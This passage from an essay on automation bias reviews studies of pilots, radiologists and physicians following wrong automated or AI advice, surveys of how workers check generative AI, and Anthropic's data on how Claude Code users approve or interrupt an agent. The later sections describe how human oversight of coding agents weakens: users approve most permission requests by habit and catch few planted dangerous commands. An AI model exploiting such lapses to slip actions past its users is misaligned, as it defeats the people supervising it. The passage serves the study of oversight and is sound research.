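| Case 1: chose the computer's route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Case 3: explored more than one general direction in detail | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Case 3: chose the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |

In the first case, a line of thunderstorms lay between Portland and the Chicago area. All 30 pilots went north of it, but six of the 10 who sketched their routes stayed farther from the storm than the computer's route did. Layton and colleagues attribute this to sketching one leg at a time. At one waypoint, these pilots had zoomed in and could see that the direct leg passed close to the forecast storm, so they considered what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Of the other 20 pilots, 18 viewed the computer's route on a map of the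 whole country and thought it looked fine.

Nine of the ten pilots who received an automatic suggestion looked at the weather radar, as did nine of the ten who sketched. However, only five of those who received a suggestion displayed the network of airways that a route has to follow, while all ten sketchers did. A record of whether pilots had consulted the weather would not have shown the differences between the groups in how closely they examined the route and whether they thought about the forecast's uncertainty.

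The computer's route was reasonable in that case, and in the second case its suggestion clearly helped. Pilots could pass a storm to the north with a tailwind or to the south against a headwind. Four of the ten who sketched routes went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three pilots in the sketching group had never displayed the winds. Of the 20 pilots who could get suggestions, 19 went north.

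Layton and colleagues designed the third case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, so that the computer would give poor advice. The program treated the weather forecast as certain and automatically suggested an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms that could merge. Pilots who requested a route free of turbulence and rain got the same route. A route to the west was safer. Four of the ten pilots with the automatic suggestion chose the eastern route, as did three of those who could request a route and one who had only sketched routes.

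Failure to look for alternatives does not seem to explain why pilots accepted the bad route. The table shows that nine of the ten pilots with the automatic suggestion explored more than one direction in detail, more than in either of the other groups. Several worked out a western route but rejected it solely because it had moderate turbulence at some altitudes near the end. They then went back to the computer's route without examining its weather as critically. One said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route to the one he had chosen.

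Layton and colleagues therefore consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation. Pilots treated the suggestion as the default, tested the alternative strictly, and accepted the suggestion when the alternative failed. An operator using the valve adviser could do the same by searching hard for signs of a blocked filter, finding none, and ordering a new valve without checking the advice against the gauges on either side of valve 3.

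Keeping people involved doesn't fully protect them either. The one sketcher who took the eastern route chose the best next waypoint each time and never compared the whole route with a western one. Another sketcher flew all the way around the storms to the east and used 24% more fuel than the western route required.

With ten pilots in each group, the difference between one and four bad choices is weak evidence by itself. If the suggestion had no effect, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 30% of the time. The first case is much more convincing, because nine of ten pilots chose the computer's route with a suggestion and two of ten chose it without one. In the fourth case, which had far fewer plausible routes, the three groups made fairly similar choices. A suggestion may matter most when people have too many possibilities to examine them all.

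Flying experience had no apparent relationship with performance, but all the pilots were professionals, so the study compared only experienced people and cannot show how novices would have done. Thousands of hours of flying were not enough to prevent the bad choices. The pilots were not wary of the program either, and one praised it by saying, "It's like delegating responsibility."

### A false warning of an engine fire

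Recognising the route planner's bad advice took some judgment. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave professional pilots a simpler problem. The pilots flew a simulated aircraft with electronic displays like those they used at work. At one point, the automated warning system displayed an engine fire message, but the other indications a fire should have produced were absent. All of the pilots shut down the engine.

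Afterwards, about two thirds of these pilots remembered at least one other sign of fire that had not been there. Mosier and colleagues describe this as erroneously remembering expected cues. Similarly, the students in Berlin reported a normal nitrogen flow because the aid's diagnosis implied one. The pilots may not have looked at the other indications, or may have looked without taking them in, and we can't tell which from their memories. This is a serious problem for any study that relies on asking professionals whether they checked, because a pilot who sincerely says "I saw the temperature rise" may be describing what a fire normally looks like.

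Shutting down an engine quickly can also be sensible. A pilot who still has one good engine may accept a small chance of an unnecessary shutdown to avoid the large loss a fire could cause. The false memories are therefore more informative than the decision alone, because they suggest that the pilots thought the evidence was stronger than it was. Mosier and colleagues also tested whether the pilots would notice things that the automation had failed to do or report, and the pilots often missed them.

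Mosier and colleagues found that making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The researchers found this second result only when they looked back through the data, so it may reflect how careful those pilots already were rather than an effect of accountability.

For comparison, Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives results for the 80 students in the related laboratory experiment, which used a flight simulator. Some students had an aid that sometimes missed events and sometimes gave wrong instructions. On average, they followed 3.92 of its 6 wrong instructions and missed 2.44 of the 6 events it failed to report. Students without an aid missed an average of only 0.18 of those 6 events.

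A high opinion of the aid can't easily explain this. Its instructions were correct 94% of the time, but the students who used it estimated about 82% on average, and they still followed about two thirds of its wrong instructions. They gave these estimates at the end, however, and may have thought more highly of the aid while using it.

The aid still helped, as students responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events with it and 83.68 without it. But the aid was right on 88 events, so a student who followed every message and never looked at a gauge would have scored 88. The real students did hardly better than that because, although they got between five and six of the aid's 12 errors right on average, they got about five of the other 88 events wrong.

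The professional pilots and the students made the same two kinds of error, so these errors are not limited to beginners. Their error rates cannot be compared, because the tasks were different and the pilots saw only one false fire message. An engine-fire warning is also an unusually strong prompt to act, since pilots practise responding to it and almost never see a false one.

### Doctors with wrong advice about X-rays

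Medical studies can compare specialists with less experienced colleagues on the same cases. In *Do as AI say* (2021), Susanne Gaube and colleagues gave 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of which was wrong. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some physicians that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

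The radiologists rated the same advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from the AI system, but the other physicians did not. Wrong advice still made diagnoses less accurate, whatever its supposed source. The radiologists' scepticism about the AI system affected their ratings of the advice more than it affected their diagnoses.

This study is one of the closest tests of how a label affects professionals, because the advice was identical and only its stated source changed. It gives little support to the idea that a more authoritative source causes more errors. But both sources may have seemed competent, and labeling one an "expert" and the other a "prototype" might have had more effect. The physicians could also see the X-ray throughout, and the study recorded their diagnoses but not how they examined the image.

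In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues studied the role of radiologists' experience. They asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to BI-RADS categories, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each image. Its suggestions were right for the first 10 images, which served as training, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

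| Radiologists | Average experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to accuracy when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the least experienced, but still misjudged more than half of the images. Most of this difference was between the middle group and the most experienced, which suggests that a few more years early in a career may not help much. The most experienced group had only five people, so the size of its advantage is uncertain.

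The gap between the last two columns combines the help that right suggestions gave with the harm that wrong ones did. For example, if a radiologist would have been right about 60% of the images unaided, a fall from 80% to 20% would consist of 20 points of help and 40 points of harm. BI-RADS categories also involve judgment, and a radiologist torn between two neighbouring categories may reasonably let a suggestion decide. A wrong suggestion would then lead to an error even if the radiologist had studied the image carefully.

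The two medical studies fit different parts of the theory of dependence, which holds that people defer when they can't judge an answer for themselves. The mammography results support the theory because the people best able to judge were also best at resisting wrong advice. But dependence can't be the whole explanation if radiologists with 15 years' experience also followed many wrong suggestions on images they were trained to read.

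### Wrong advice from a language model

A chatbot gives physicians its reasoning as well as a diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, conventional medical resources, or both.

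Half of the physicians received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. They scored an average of 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the physicians whose recommendations were unaltered. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7.3 to 20.7). If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, it averaged about 28 points on those cases.

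The trial is more relevant than the X-ray studies to everyday use of chatbots because physicians did not have to read the recommendations and could consult other sources if they doubted one. Wrong advice still lowered their scores. But it is not possible to tell from the scores how many physicians looked anything up, or whether those who did were the ones who caught the errors. A physician might, for example, have checked a recommendation against a textbook and misunderstood the textbook.

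Even after the training, physicians evidently still accepted some wrong advice. The training may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. AFIRA's users learned more from missed alarms in practice than from a warning, which suggests that a different kind of training might work better. A medical course could have physicians diagnose cases with a chatbot that is sometimes wrong, and then show them which errors they accepted.

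### Planted errors and people who know they are in a study

In all of these experiments, as in the simulated plants, the researchers either created the errors or chose cases that would produce them. The number of people misled depends heavily on which errors the researchers choose. Physicians would easily reject a diagnosis of a broken leg based on a chest X-ray, but they might all accept a diagnosis that even specialists dispute. The percentage of people misled in one of these studies therefore applies only to the errors used in that study.

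The frequency of errors also matters. The mammography system was wrong on 30% of the images after training, and the altered chatbot was wrong on half of the cases. A radiologist who knew this would have had good reason to distrust every suggestion, and professionals would soon stop using a system with such a record at work. With a more reliable system, they would see far fewer errors, but they may catch a smaller share of them because they have less reason to check each answer.

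Suppose an adviser is wrong about 300 of 1,000 patients and its users catch half of the errors, so 150 wrong answers get through. If a second adviser is wrong about only 10 of 1,000 patients and its users catch none of the errors, 10 get through. Patients are better off with the second adviser, even though its users catch a smaller share of the errors.

Taking part in a study also changes how people behave, and could make them check more or less than they would at work. A pilot in a simulator knows that somebody is recording the flight, which encourages care, but also knows that nobody will die, which could reduce it. Physicians who diagnose written cases for an experiment can't examine the patient, order another test or ask a nurse, as they naturally would at work. A hospital could learn more by recording which test results physicians opened before acting on a system's advice. It could not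 ethically plant dangerous errors in real patients' records, so it would have to wait for the system to make mistakes and would need a reliable way to identify them afterwards.

### Drug-safety alerts that clinicians override

Records from hospitals and clinics show that professionals often reject advice. When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, the system may warn that the patient is allergic to it or that it interacts with another drug. In a 2006 review, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of such alerts. Karen Nanji and colleagues (2014) found that clinicians treating outpatients overrode 53% of about 157,000 alerts.

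Users can be expected to override many alerts if most are not worth acting on, so these figures need not contradict the experiments, in which professionals followed too much wrong advice. Woods describes work with Robert Sorkin that treats a warning system and its user as two decision makers in sequence. In their analysis, a warning quickly loses its value as evidence if the system leans towards reporting a problem, even if it is good at telling real problems from false ones.

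To see how strong this effect is, suppose 10 of every 1,000 prescriptions are dangerous. A hospital can set its system to warn at the slightest sign of danger or only when the signs are strong. The comparison below uses the standard model from signal detection theory and assumes the system can tell dangerous prescriptions from safe ones equally well at both settings.

| | Warns readily | Warns sparingly |
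|---|---|---|
| Dangerous prescriptions that trigger an alert | 9 of 10 | About 5 of 10 |
| Safe prescriptions that trigger an alert | 198 of 990 | About 20 of 990 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 4% | 21% |
| Time to investigate every alert, at 30 seconds each | 104 minutes | 13 minutes |

With the first setting, a doctor who overrides every alert without reading it will be right 96% of the time. A company that sells the software might still prefer this setting, since people may blame it for a danger its system missed but rarely for an unnecessary alert. The unnecessary alerts take up the doctor's time and attention, and the doctor may then override one of the nine alerts that mattered.

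A doctor who overrides an alert has not necessarily checked it carefully. The doctor may have read the patient's notes first or dismissed the alert by reflex, and the log entry is the same in both cases. When Nanji and colleagues had a sample of overrides reviewed, only about 53% were appropriate.

An alert arrives after a doctor has chosen a drug, so the easiest response is to override it and keep the original plan. A doctor who asks a chatbot about a puzzling patient has no settled plan yet, so the easiest response is to accept the answer. If doctors were simply saving effort, they would override most alerts and accept most requested opinions, without checking either. This could explain why they treat the two differently even if their general attitude to computers stays the same.

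Doctors also tend to request advice on questions they find difficult, where they have less knowledge to judge the answer. Alerts often concern matters the doctor has already considered. For example, a patient may have taken two interacting drugs together for years under regular supervision, and the system may give the same warning at every renewal. After the tenth warning, the doctor has good evidence that it doesn't apply to this patient. The doctor has no such history to draw on when a chatbot answers a new question.

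But people also accept advice they did not ask for when it is infrequent and usually good. The pilots all acted on the engine-fire message, which none of them had requested. A fire warning is rare, urgent and nearly always true, while a drug alert may be the thirtieth of the morning and useless. The pilots in the route-planning study also readily accepted unrequested suggestions, which appeared once per flight and were usually good. If a hospital set up a chatbot to comment on every prescription, and most of its comments were unnecessary, doctors would probably learn to dismiss them as they dismiss alerts, even if they still trusted the chatbot's answers to their own questions.

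## Surveys and usage records

Most evidence about how people check today's AI systems in ordinary use comes from asking users or from logs kept by the companies that run the systems. Users can't report lapses they didn't notice, and logs don't record checks made outside the system.

### What knowledge workers count as critical thinking

For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI, mostly ChatGPT, at work at least once a week. All six of Lee's co-authors worked for Microsoft, which sells such tools.

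Each participant described three occasions when they had used AI for their work, which gave 936 usable examples. They first read about what critical thinking could mean, such as checking the tone of an email or the accuracy of some code, and then answered yes or no to whether they had done any in each example. They answered yes for 555 (59%).

Critical thinking covered much more than checking, so this is not a rate of checking. The table lists some of the activities people described in their own words.

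| Activity | People who mentioned it (of 319) | Is it checking? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the output against clear criteria, such as whether code runs | 125 | Often |
| Comparing the answer with outside sources or their own knowledge | 114 | Yes |
| Judging whether it was logical, relevant or practical | 77 | Sometimes |
| Changing the style | 45 | No |
| Writing or revising the request | 30 | No |
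| Looking up the sources that the AI cited | 23 | Yes |

A nurse compared a pamphlet for diabetic patients with her hospital's guidelines, and a researcher toned down the boastful language in an abstract. Both activities counted as critical thinking, but only the nurse's was a check. Some people probably also made checks they didn't think to mention.

### Confidence in the AI and in oneself

For each example, participants also gave three ratings from 1 to 5: how confident they were in the AI's ability to do the task (*A*), in their own ability to do it without AI (*S*), and in their ability to evaluate the AI's output (*E*). Lee and colleagues used these ratings, along with age, occupation and other factors, to predict whether people reported critical thinking. Their model has the form

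log(odds of "yes") = constant − 0.69*A* + 0.26*S* + 0.31*E* + other factors

Each extra point of confidence in the AI halves the odds that someone reports critical thinking. If they had a 59% chance of reporting it, one more point would reduce that chance to 42%. One more point of confidence in their own ability to do the task would instead raise it to 65%, and one more in their ability to evaluate the output would raise it to 66%.

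Confidence in the AI's ability to do a particular task is almost the same as perceived expertise, so this result bears directly on whether perceived expertise reduces checking. People's general trust in generative AI, by contrast, had almost no relationship with critical thinking once the statistical model included the other ratings. Lee and colleagues suggest that the ratings for each task may already have captured the effect of general trust. Asking people only how much they trust AI in general may therefore reveal little about when they examine its answers.

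The signs of the coefficients fit the rule from the pump studies, in which people rely on a machine when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence. The sizes fit less well. If only the difference mattered, a worker who rated both the AI and themselves at 4 would be as likely to report critical thinking as one who rated both at 2. In the survey's model, the two extra points on each scale change the log odds by

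2 × (−0.69 + 0.26) = −0.86

which cuts the odds by more than half. Confidence in the AI seems to matter more than self-confidence, although both estimates are uncertain.

The two lines of research also measured different things. The pump studies predicted whether people would do the work themselves or leave it to automatic control, while the survey collected people's accounts of how they had thought about work they had already given to an AI. Someone who trusted their own skill enough to write a report without AI could not offer that report as an example. The experimenters knew exactly what was wrong with each pump, but nobody measured how accurate the AI was on the 936 tasks.

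The negative relationship between confidence in the AI and examining its answers is hard to interpret. Confidence may lead people to examine answers less, but people who rarely examine answers also find few errors, which would keep their confidence high. Some tasks may also be easy for the AI, so that people are rightly confident and have little to examine. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not establish causation.

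### Reasons for not looking closely

Participants who had not thought critically gave reasons that correspond well to the quantities in the rule for when people check. Of these participants, 83 mentioned trusting the AI or relying on it (a high *p*), 55 said the task was too trivial to matter (a low *L*), and 44 said they lacked time (a high *c*). Another 58 said they had difficulty inspecting the AI's answers (a low *d*), for example because they didn't know the subject.

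The last group fits the theory of dependence, as does the finding that people reported more critical thinking when they felt able to evaluate the output. Some participants doubted their ability to write, for example, a legal letter, and accepted the AI's version by default. A salesperson with a daily quota said instead that pausing over the results would defeat the purpose of using AI to save time.

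Eleven people said that scrutiny was not part of their job. One of them wrote marketing material and left verification to another part of the team. A survey of individuals would record no critical thinking in that case, even if a colleague checked every sentence.

These explanations may make participants' decisions sound more reasoned than they were. Someone who accepted an answer out of habit can easily think of a sensible reason when a researcher asks for one. Participants also sometimes confused putting less effort into the task with putting less into critical thinking, often when they were satisfied with the AI's answer. About 72% of them were under 35. All of them used AI weekly, so the sample excludes people who had tried it and given up.

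### Two in three employees

In a much larger survey, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) asked about something closer to checking. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* reports that two in three employees rely on AI output without evaluating the information in it, and that over half have made mistakes in their work because of AI. According to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page, the study covered more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG helped fund it, and a University of Melbourne team conducted it independently.

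The figure of two in three counts people, so it doesn't show how many answers go unchecked. Suppose every employee evaluates 19 answers out of 20 and lets one through at random. After 20 answers, the share who have relied on at least one without evaluating it is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

or nearly two thirds. The share would be about the same if two thirds of employees never evaluated anything and the rest always did. The first workplace might have no problem at all, particularly if the unchecked answers were suggestions for the title of a slide.

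The figure for mistakes is also hard to interpret because it leaves out mistakes that nobody has discovered. People who evaluate answers carefully may find more of their own mistakes, so a company that trained its staff to check could see reported mistakes rise at first.

In the same survey, 54% of the public were wary about trusting AI, and employees had a similar level of trust. Wariness evidently does not stop people from using answers they haven't evaluated. Gillespie and colleagues found that people had more faith in AI's technical ability than in its safety, security or effect on society. An employee who worries about privacy may still trust a chatbot's expertise enough to believe it can summarise a contract correctly.

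### Chatbot answers that look finished

Anthropic has published several studies of how people use its chatbot, Claude, and its programming tool, Claude Code. The company has access to records that outside researchers lack, but it is studying its own products, and it relied on Claude to classify much of what users did.

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined 9,830 conversations from one week in January. Claude recorded whether each conversation contained any of 11 behaviours that Anthropic considers signs of skilled use. In 1,209 of them, Claude had produced something like a document, code or an interactive tool. The table compares these 1,209 conversations with the rest.

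| Behaviour | Difference when Claude produced such an item (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| User clarifies the goal | +14.7 |
| User specifies a format | +14.5 |
| User asks for further refinements | +9.7 |
| User questions Claude's reasoning | −3.1 |
| User checks facts | −3.7 |
| User points out missing context | −5.2 |

People gave more instructions but questioned the result less. Perhaps a polished document looks finished, so readers see no need to question it. This would resemble the way a source's apparent expertise persuades people. The pattern is a little surprising because these conversations also had more refinement, which generally went with much more questioning.

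How much a 3.7-point drop matters depends on the starting rate. If people normally checked facts in 8% of conversations, the drop would remove almost half of the checks, but if they did so in 50%, it would remove only about 7%. Questioning Claude's reasoning is also a poor measure of checking, because it included only requests for Claude to explain itself.

Anthropic offers two other explanations. People who ask for a web page may care more about its appearance than about facts. They may also test it outside the conversation. Someone who has asked for a program can learn more by running it than by questioning Claude about it. If users do test this way, they could be checking most effectively when the conversation shows the least checking.

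The sample also included only conversations with several exchanges, so it missed the users who matter most here, those who asked one question, copied the answer and left. To find out whether a polished appearance reduces checking, an experimenter could show some people the claims as plain text and others the same claims as a formatted report, then record who looked them up.

### Advice and supervision in one session

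Claude Code is a coding agent, a program that reads and edits a user's files and runs commands on their computer. Its users sometimes take its advice and sometimes supervise its work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and found that users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only about 20% of those about how to do it.

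Suppose an engineer at the valve plant wants to know why the alarm display is slow. The agent suggests that the program reads the whole fault history at every update, and proposes storing recent faults separately. She has to decide whether to accept the diagnosis and the recommendation. She then lets the agent rewrite the program, watches the changes, and stops it when it starts to edit the wrong file. When the agent reports that it has finished, she again has a claim to check.

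Systems often give advice even after they have begun the work. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), 35% of the times Claude Code stopped itself, it did so to offer the user a choice between approaches. A study that classified each session as only advice or only control would miss these changes of role.

Users with more expertise delegated more. In sessions that Claude rated as expert, each request led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with about five in novice sessions. Experts can give an agent fuller instructions, and the records don't include people who preferred to write the code by hand. This may be why the result differs from the pump studies, which might lead one to expect skilled people to keep more of the work for themselves.

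Claude judged expertise partly by what users asked it to verify and by whether they corrected it or it corrected them. Users who visibly checked the work were therefore more likely to receive a high rating, so we can't conclude from these ratings that experts check more.

### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

At the time of the autonomy study, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, but users could choose to approve all actions automatically. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did it in more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5% for new users.

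Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the system, from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary. The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The interruption rate nearly doubled, but 91% of turns still ran without an interruption.

The change resembles a move from taking advice to supervising a pump, because the user stops judging separate proposals and instead watches a continuing process. But the rise in interruptions is weak evidence that users are watching more closely, because users who have switched off approval requests can no longer stop a bad action by refusing permission and can only interrupt it.

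A rough calculation shows how much this could explain. Let *m* be the percentage of turns that users interrupt when they approve actions one by one, and *a* the percentage when approval is automatic. If turns divide between the two modes as sessions do, and neither rate changes with experience, then

0.8*m* + 0.2*a* = 5 for new users

0.6*m* + 0.4*a* = 9 for experienced users

The solution is *m* = 1 and *a* = 21, so the change of mode could account for the whole rise only if users interrupted 21 times as often with automatic approval. That difference seems too large, so something else probably contributed. Experienced users may watch more closely, or they may take on harder tasks that need more correction, as Anthropic acknowledges.

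In Anthropic's sample, users made 32% of interruptions to supply missing technical context or corrections, 17% because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because they had already received enough help to continue alone. If the 32% also applies to experienced users, they interrupted to inform or correct the agent in about 3% of turns. They would then have caught most of the agent's mistakes as they happened if it went wrong in 4% of turns, but only about one in seven if it went wrong in 20%.

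Counting interruptions can also understate how much users monitor. An engineer who watches every change and finds nothing wrong leaves the same record as one who isn't watching. Another may prefer to let the agent finish and then run the tests, which is often a better check than watching it work. Anthropic points out that software is unusually easy to test, and that users may be slower to adopt this kind of supervision in fields where verifying the output takes as much expertise as producing it.

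Anthropic's staff intervened 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The drop was probably appropriate, since the agent needed less help.

The experienced users may also be unrepresentative. The records covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared the following February, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who found the agent unreliable would probably have stopped using it long before reaching that number, so their departure may partly explain the difference between new and experienced users.

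### Permission given by habit

A fall in approvals reduces checking only if people were checking when they approved. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users grant 97% of permission requests. The post argues that an automated check should replace most of these requests, so Anthropic had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. A high approval rate is not a fault in itself, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were acceptable.

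Users reject far more of the agent's plans (39%) than of its individual permission requests (3%), so they don't accept everything it proposes. A plan arrives before the work starts and describes choices that users usually want to make themselves. They may reject it because they prefer another design, even if they have found no error. Permission requests come repeatedly during the work, and most concern routine commands. Users may respond to them by reflex, like the doctors who override drug alerts, except that here the easiest response is to agree.

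Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study to see whether people were reading the requests. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what was being measured. Once in each session, the text of a request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

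Learned carelessness predicts this decline, but the students in Berlin did not show it over 20 correct diagnoses. However, those students were told to check every diagnosis, and they received far fewer diagnoses than the testers received requests. The testers may also have become tired, or those who approved requests quickly may have reached the fiftieth request more often. They worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer at work. The study recorded refusals, so it can't distinguish testers who didn't read the command from those who read it and missed the danger.

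If ordinary users are about as inattentive as these testers, they catch only about one dangerous command in seven, so they lose little protection by switching to automatic approval. A developer who had been reading every command would lose much more. Watching the agent would not fully replace that review, because a command that deletes a database may finish before anyone can interrupt it.
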